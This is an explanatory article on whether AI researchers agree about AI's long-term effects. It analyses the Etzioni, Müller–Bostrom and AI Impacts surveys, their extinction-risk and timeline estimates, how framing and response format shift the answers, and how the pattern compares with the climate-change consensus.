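# Expert opinion on the long-term effects of AI: whether a consensus exists and who counts as an expert

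## What would count as an expert consensus on AI's long-term effects?

Researchers have polled specialists about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) for more than fifty years. They usually ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and the chance that it would cause humanity lasting harm or extinction. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues working in or near machine intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of a machine "takeover" of human affairs thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. Later polls have reached thousands of researchers, and people on both sides of the public debate cite them as evidence of what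 "AI experts" believe. Whether the answers amount to a consensus depends partly on the answers themselves and partly on how one defines consensus.

### The 2016 dispute

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He argued against Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

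Etzioni's evidence was a one-question poll, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent the question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so by his count 92.5% of respondents did not foresee superintelligence. He concluded that few of the people who should know regard AI as a threat.

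Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing, not about a threat. Russell was one of the 80 respondents and had answered "more than 25 years", even though he believed in the danger. The two suggested another headline for the same data: "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Both counts are arithmetically right, and both include the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years", who expect superintelligence eventually but not soon.

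To measure actual concern, Dafoe and Russell used a poll that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom and Müller asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors replied, and more than half of those 29 gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Answers varied a good deal between groups. The last column of the table below is the sum of the average probabilities for the two bad outcomes.

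| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom reported a combined figure of about one chance in three of a bad outcome. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences they had organised or hosted, and those people were gloomier than the rest. The most-cited authors alone gave one chance in five, which is still hard to reconcile with Etzioni's headline. That headline resulted more from his question than from his choice of respondents. The two polls hardly conflict on timing, as Dafoe and Russell noted. Dafoe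 was not neutral, since FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked, listed him as a research associate, but anyone can check the comparison from the published figures. Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed on the need for data.

A sampling frame is the list from which pollsters choose whom to invite. Etzioni used the roll of AAAI fellows, while Müller and Bostrom pooled results from four lists. Even with a good frame, a survey can suffer from non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. If many sceptics did the same, the results would lean towards early dates. To test for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly selected non-respondents to reply, and three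 did. Two of the three belonged to the group of most-cited authors, and both expected HLMI earlier than that group's original respondents had. This is mildly reassuring, but two people are too few to show much.

### When, what follows, and how good or bad

"Long-term effects" covers at least three separate questions: when very capable AI will arrive, what will follow if it does, and how good or bad that would be. Etzioni conflated separate questions when he inferred "no threat" from "not soon".

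Predicting when advanced AI will arrive requires knowledge of AI methods and how fast they are improving, and some knowledge of chips, energy and investment. Forecasting skill also helps. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly from geopolitical tournaments, but may have no background in AI. The answer also depends on the definition of advanced AI, so two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Müller and Bostrom set the bar at matching a typical human in most professions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI as AI that does better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Etzioni asked the fellows in his survey about AI well beyond the best human brains in nearly everything, including social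 skills.

AI's long-term effects depend partly on the technical questions of how quickly the machines keep improving and whether people can control them. They also depend on what companies, armies and governments do with the machines, which economists, political scientists and historians of technology know more about than programmers do. Müller and Bostrom asked about one narrow part of this, the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 90% among people from the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors.

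Judging how good or bad the result would be requires all of this knowledge and also a view about values. Nearly everyone would call human extinction a catastrophe, but people with identical forecasts could still disagree about whether a world in which machines do all the work and make most of the decisions would be good, and training in machine learning does not settle that.

Past research found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and rating its risk high, according to a Slate Star Codex blog post discussing an earlier survey. A person can think AI is distant but dangerous, as Russell did, or close but harmless.

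Headlines also tend to hide how these questions combine. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, so their 31% chance of a bad outcome is conditional on HLMI arriving. The chance of an AI catastrophe this century is the probability that AGI arrives in time multiplied by the probability of catastrophe this century if it does. If one forecaster puts these at 90% and 10%, and another puts both at 30%, they both get 9% even though they disagree widely about each probability.

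*The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller's review of philosophical work on the subject, describes the philosopher Steve Fuller's distinction between "accidental" and "essential" consensus. A consensus is accidental when individuals come to the same belief for separate reasons, and essential when a group decides together by shared standards of evidence. Fuller's model case of an accidental consensus is a random group of people answering a survey, who may not even understand the question in the same way. He counts only the essential kind as genuine. Miller is less strict and thinks it is enough for a community to share its terms, its basic picture of the subject and its standards of evidence, whatever its members privately believe.

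### Similar numbers, shared worry, common policy

People who claim an expert consensus about AI may mean that experts give similar estimates, that they agree a risk is not negligible, or that they agree on what to do. These claims differ widely. Suppose, for example, that five forecasters put the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

The median, or middle answer, of the five forecasts is 5%, and the mean is 17.2%. A journalist could accurately write either that the typical expert says 5% or that experts on average say 17%. If the most worried forecaster moved from 60% to 95%, the mean would rise to 24.2% and the median would not change. Neither figure shows the spread of the forecasts, which is 60 percentage points. If consensus means giving similar estimates, this group does not have one.

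Real polls show the same gap between median and mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI authors, who gave a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for an even chance of HLMI, but a mean of 2081, because they could pick years as late as 5000 and none before 2012. Individual experts can differ even more than the invented five. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who puts it at effectively zero.

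Whether the five agree that the risk is "not negligible" depends on the threshold. Four of them put it at 1% or more, which looks like a broad consensus, but only two put it at 10% or more. Anyone who claims such a consensus should therefore say what probability they mean, and questions about "concern" don't measure that. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least roughly a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but reporting only the first figure would misrepresent the people who hold both.

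Agreement on policy can exist without either of the other two kinds. All five forecasters might want outside experts to test powerful AI systems before release, even the one at 0%, because testing also catches security holes and ordinary defects. Five people who all answered 5% could still split over whether to halt AI development, since some would think the benefits of continuing were worth that risk and others would find taking it monstrous. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a consensus about action. It covers what researchers should work on, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, and a person could endorse that item whether their own estimate was 1% or 60%.

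### The comparison with climate change

The consensus that people are causing global warming is the usual standard of comparison, and researchers have measured it in two ways. One is to count papers. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, classified abstracts that matched the search term "global climate change" and, in Miller's account, found none that were sceptical. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) reports a later count that found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000. A separate search, using keywords meant to find sceptical papers, found 28.

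The other way to measure consensus is to ask scientists. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* credits Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman with the first such measurement among climate experts, published in 2009. About 80% of the Earth scientists in their survey agreed that humans were causing warming, rising to 97.4% among actively publishing climate scientists. A decade later Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, invited 10,929 geoscientists and received 2,780 replies. They independently checked which respondents had published on climate change. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 98.7% agreed that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, as did all of those with 20 or more papers on the subject in five years.

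Only a quarter of the invited geoscientists replied, a lower rate than Etzioni's. Non-response bias would be a serious worry if the survey stood alone, but a count of papers, which doesn't depend on response rates, gives the same result. Counting machine-learning papers would not provide the same check for AI's long-term effects, because a typical paper describes a method and its test scores and takes no position on those effects. Publications on the question at issue also gave climate researchers a natural way to identify experts.

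The scientists behind the climate figures share a body of evidence. According to Miller, Oreskes argues that their consensus deserves trust because the theory has inductive support, has made successful predictions, has survived attempts to refute it, explains what scientists observe, and draws on different types of evidence that converge. Miller adds, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the parties use the same terms and standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and the group is socially diverse. Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

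AI forecasting does poorly on common terms, as the three different thresholds for very capable AI show, and worse on converging evidence. Grace and colleagues list several attempts, collected in a 2023 review, to calculate from explicit models when human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive. The median dates were 2052 for a model based on comparisons with biology, 2064 for one based on emulating the brain, later than 2100 for two others, and later than 3000 for one that counted the insights still needed. The field's record on diversity is mixed. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline and 20 gave philosophy, and the form did not list economics or political science.

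The comparison is a little unfair to AI researchers. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously about the cause of warming they have already measured. The questions pollsters ask about AI are more like asking how much harm climate change will have done by 2100, which the figures of 97% and above do not cover.

AI now has something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on contributions from more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The IPCC's wording on human influence on the climate grew firmer, from "very likely" in 2007 to "extremely likely" in 2013 and "unequivocal" in 2021. The 2026 AI report, however, cautions that experts' views vary widely on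 how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

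## What did the 2023 AI Impacts survey ask, and what did researchers answer?

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who have published AI papers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in October, had the most respondents. The latest results are from the 2024 survey and came out in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

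The series asks about two thresholds. The first, HLMI, is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The second, full automation of labour (FAOL), is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, and both exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

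Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures from the 2024 survey. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18%.

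| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Want more priority for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

Even the 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. The survey team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the team invites people who have published at certain venues, and those companies publish there less and less.

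### How the survey worked

For the 2023 survey, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at least one paper in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Replies came from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. Etzioni's survey and Müller and Bostrom's survey had higher response rates from most of their groups, but their lists were much shorter.

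Respondents could take $50 or have it given to charity. The team had first tried the survey on two small groups and offered money to only one. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk would have less effect on who replied. Funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

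Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, explains that most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that the survey could include more questions without taking up too much of anyone's time. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI, 774 about FAOL and 1,345 about a list of worrying scenarios. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, though critics have sometimes taken the smaller numbers as a sign that people refused to answer. Random selection keeps each smaller group representative of all the respondents, though a figure based on 700 answers is less precise than one based on 2,700. It cannot ensure that the respondents are representative of the people who ignored the invitation.

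Most of the questions have stayed the same since 2016, which makes the surveys easier to compare than polls by different teams. The main change is in who receives them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) states that the 2016 and 2022 surveys both went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added the other four venues. But the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider list probably explains little of the change in the results.

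### From three guesses to one date

Respondents estimated the timing of HLMI in one of two formats. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half received three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and gave the probability of HLMI by each.

The team then turned each person's three points into a curve showing the probability that HLMI has arrived by any given year. For this it used the gamma distribution, a standard way of modelling waiting times. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and the team chose the pair whose curve came closest to the person's three points. Finally it averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and there are n people, the combined forecast is

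F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose, for example, that only two people answer. Anna gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben gives the same probabilities for 16, 50 and 117 years. Gamma curves with a shape of 2 fit both sets of answers almost exactly, with a scale of 6 years for Anna and 30 for Ben. For a shape of 2 and a scale of s years, the formula for the curve is 1 − (1 + t/s)e^(−t/s), which gives these values:

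| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average reaches 50% just after year 20. This is well before year 30, the midpoint between Anna's and Ben's 50% dates, because Anna is fairly sure that HLMI will have arrived by year 20.

If a third person, Carla, answers "never", the 2023 team's method replaces her answer with 100 million years, so her curve stays at practically zero over any relevant period. The average of the three curves doesn't reach 50% until about year 50, when Anna is at almost 100%, Ben at 50% and Carla at 0%. Adding Carla makes the combined date 30 years later, though neither Anna nor Ben has changed their mind. A date such as 2047 therefore describes the group as a whole and may not be close to a typical member's answer.

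Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. Some of these make little difference. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and according to Grace and colleagues it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. Others could matter more. Taking the midpoint of Anna's and Ben's dates would be as easy to defend as averaging their curves, but it gives an answer ten years later.

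### When researchers expected human-level machines

The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, those dates were 2029 and 2060. For FAOL, the 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, while the 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2164. The two definitions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the 2023 survey's 50% date for FAOL is about 70 years later than its 50% date for HLMI. At least part of that gap is probably a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by wording or format.

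Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by only one year, while the FAOL date moved 28 years further away. Then the HLMI date came 13 years closer in about 14 months. Grace and colleagues tested the changes in both dates among people who had received fixed probabilities and found that neither was likely to be due to chance. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers were probably reacting to it and to that year's other advances. It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but if a year's news can move the date by 13 years, the 2022 forecast had a weak basis, and the 2023 forecast may have had one too.

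The survey also approached the question indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 years for FAOL. The comparison is rough, because human-level performance in one area is much less than HLMI and 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been speeding up.

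In the paper's graph of these forecasts, a shaded band around each curve marks the 95% confidence interval, which measures how precisely the survey estimated the average respondent's view. The 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 one, but this doesn't show that agreement grew. The band's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of respondents, and the 2023 survey had almost four times as many, so the band would have become about half as wide even if opinions were just as scattered. The individual forecasts, some of which the graph also plots, remained very far apart.

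Some of that variation is geographic. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Many respondents also thought their views were unusual. Of the 671 who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 46% answered "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

### What would follow, and how good or bad it would be

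Several questions were about what would happen after HLMI. One described the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do nearly all research would speed up the improvement of AI itself, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that this argument was broadly correct. The median probability of a dramatic acceleration in technology was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30 years.

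The survey then asked everyone to assume HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the 2,704 responses, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) has the medians from the 2016 survey.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 10% | 23% |
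| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most respondents expected very large effects and were unsure whether they would be good or bad.

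Respondents' forecasts of outcomes have not tracked their forecasts of dates. From 2016 to 2022, the expected date of HLMI barely changed, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell by half to 10%, where it remained in 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the expected date moved much closer, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. This is consistent with earlier surveys, which found a weak link between expecting AI soon and thinking it dangerous.

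Surveys by other teams have produced lower or less alarming figures for the worst case. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 poll of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. That poll used a different definition of HLMI, so its result is not strictly comparable with the 2023 survey's. In a 2022 poll of 327 researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

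### The three questions about extinction

"Extremely bad" could mean many things, so the survey also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three were about an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each began "What probability do you put on" and continued as follows:

| Question | Event | Answers in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
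|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | the same event as in the general question, within the next hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

With the 38% who gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes, these are the source of the often-quoted range of 38% to 51%.

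The median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 10% when the question asked about losing control of AI, but 5% when it asked about AI in general. These answers look inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome (a group of people could also use it to build weapons). But different people answered the two questions, and the share who answered 10% or more was 51% for the first and 47% for the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The medians exaggerate this difference because very few answers lie between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of people answer 10% or more.

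The same thing happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but answers overall shifted only modestly. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three questions in 2024 gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% when the 2023 answers are pooled in the same way. That difference of four or five percentage points is still larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. The mean for the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

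*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that put an adapted version of the general question to an audience at Harvard, reports the 2023 mean of 16%. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the general question and the outcomes question as close, which is true of the medians, but 16% is much higher than the mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. The difference is odd because the outcomes question told people to assume that HLMI would exist, which if anything should have raised their estimates. Perhaps having to divide 100% among five outcomes limited extreme answers, or perhaps some people regarded a severe loss of human power as merely "on balance bad". Someone quoting "the average AI researcher" on extinction could therefore cite either mean.

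None of these averages describes the group well. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to the commentator Richard Hanania's newsletter article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

### Where respondents agreed and where they split

Hanania's verdict is fair for the probability of extinction but too sweeping for the survey as a whole. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. Someone worried only about biased hiring software could want more of it, so the 70% does not measure how many respondents fear extinction.

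Respondents agreed even more widely about some nearer dangers. The survey listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79% thought so about the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. The 2024 figures were similar, and in that survey fewer than half felt the same about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%) or AI that causes a catastrophe (43%). Grace and colleagues note that people may call something concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers do not show which they meant. Someone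 could rank deepfakes first because they are likely and still give extinction a 10% chance.

Respondents gave mixed answers about the arguments for danger. The survey summarised a problem Stuart Russell had described, that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Asked about people's concerns over future risks from AI, 55% said they were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. The survey didn't ask whose concerns respondents had in mind, and a researcher who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe may well believe that most of the public's fears are unfounded.

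No speed of AI progress had majority support. The survey asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected every project equally. This assumption removes the worry that a country or company that slowed down would lose to its rivals. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the 2024 survey, 34% preferred slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster progress. The share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

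## How far do the answers depend on wording and on who replied?

For several topics, the AI Impacts team wrote more than one version of a question and randomly assigned respondents to a version. A large difference between the answers therefore comes from the questions rather than the respondents. Some differences in the 2023 survey are so large that they cast doubt on what the answers measure.

### Tasks and occupations

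The largest difference is between the dates given for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations. The dates were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every or nearly every job.

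Forecasts for narrower milestones have the same problem. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI could fully take over the work of a surgeon or an AI researcher, and when it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The combined forecast for each of the three is later than the one for HLMI, even though HLMI by definition includes everything that surgeons, AI researchers and mathematicians do.

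Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they offer some possible explanations. It may be purely a framing effect, in which people have the same event in mind but date it differently because one question mentions tasks and the other occupations. Or respondents may see the two as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Someone might think, for instance, that running a hospital takes more than doing all the tasks in the job description.

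Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so anyone who feared a world war or an economic collapse also had a reason to give a later date for FAOL. This could explain some of the 69-year gap, but not all of it unless respondents thought such a disruption very likely.

The order of the questions may matter more. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) or health care (56), and estimated a date for it before answering the FAOL question. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who is asked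 about "every task" without that preparation. If so, the FAOL date may be the more considered of the two, or the exercise may have made people dwell too much on the obstacles. Nobody in the HLMI group did the same exercise first, so the data can't show how much it affected the answers.

The exact wording is easy to lose when other people quote the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a weakness of expert surveys, but it gives Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of HLMI instead of the survey's. A wait of several decades between HLMI and full automation would be quite reasonable under that definition, but it is much harder to defend under the one the 2023 respondents read.

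### Naming a year or giving a probability

The format of the answer also mattered. Among the 875 people who were given fixed probabilities for HLMI and named the years, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Among the 837 who were given fixed years and named the probabilities, it reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' forecasts.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the question format affected answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey, and that it also had an effect in the earlier pilot studies. Forecasting researchers already knew of such differences but had no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate answers. The direction of the effect also varies. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers guessed the public's forecasts of when an AI system with subjective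 experience will exist. Those who guessed the probability the public would give for 2034 gave a median of 50%, while those who guessed the year for which the public would give a 50% probability gave a median of 2040. The fixed date produced the earlier forecast in this case, so adding or subtracting a standard number of years can't correct for the format.

A person with a settled view would give matching answers in both formats. Anna, the invented respondent, would answer the other version by reading points off the same curve, giving 50% for 10 years and about 85% for 20. If everyone were like Anna, the two halves of the sample would have produced nearly the same date. But one date was twice as far away as the other, so many respondents must have worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever hints they found in the question. The averages don't show how many did so, and some people in both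 groups may have had firm views.

Some respondents also misunderstood the task. The team checked 2,752 people's answers to the date questions and found that 206 of them had given probabilities that fell over time, as if AI were more likely to reach a milestone within 10 years than within 20. Of these, 67 had given sets of probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, so they were probably dividing 100% among the dates instead of giving a running total. The team removed these answers. Similar mistakes would have stayed in if the probabilities happened to rise over time.

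The respondents may still know something about AI's future. A researcher could have a good idea of what today's systems lack but no practice in turning that into a date. A survey that records only the date mixes the researcher's knowledge with the effect of the format, and the format alone can move the result by 17 years.

### Very small probabilities

Questions about extinction are also difficult because few people have any feel for small probabilities. The best evidence comes from a side experiment to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris,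 2024).

Karger's team recruited several hundred college graduates online and asked them some of the tournament's questions. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. The team then showed the same people eight or ten examples of known odds, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

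The first AI estimate, a 2% chance of extinction, is 600,000 times the second, a 1 in 30 million chance. In a world of eight billion people, the first means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A government would spend enormous sums on prevention if it believed the first estimate, but would have little reason to spend anything if it believed the second.

The lower answers aren't necessarily better. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the smallest of the example odds, and several people picked the smallest that remained. They may have had no idea of the scale, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list". Answers given as percentages can be just as vague at the high end. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and then put the chance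 at about 15%.

Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the odds for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger says that one case proves little, but researchers can repeat the exercise with many known risks to find which way of asking gives the most accurate answers.

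There is no such check for extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts this with car insurance, where an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Nobody has records of cases similar to extinction by AI. Tests on stings and lightning might show how to ask people for small probabilities, but they can't show whether the answers about AI are right.

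As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though knowledge of AI and quantitative training could make it smaller. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, although one might expect practice in thinking about unlikely events to lower their estimates. This is weak reassurance, because those respondents may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried.

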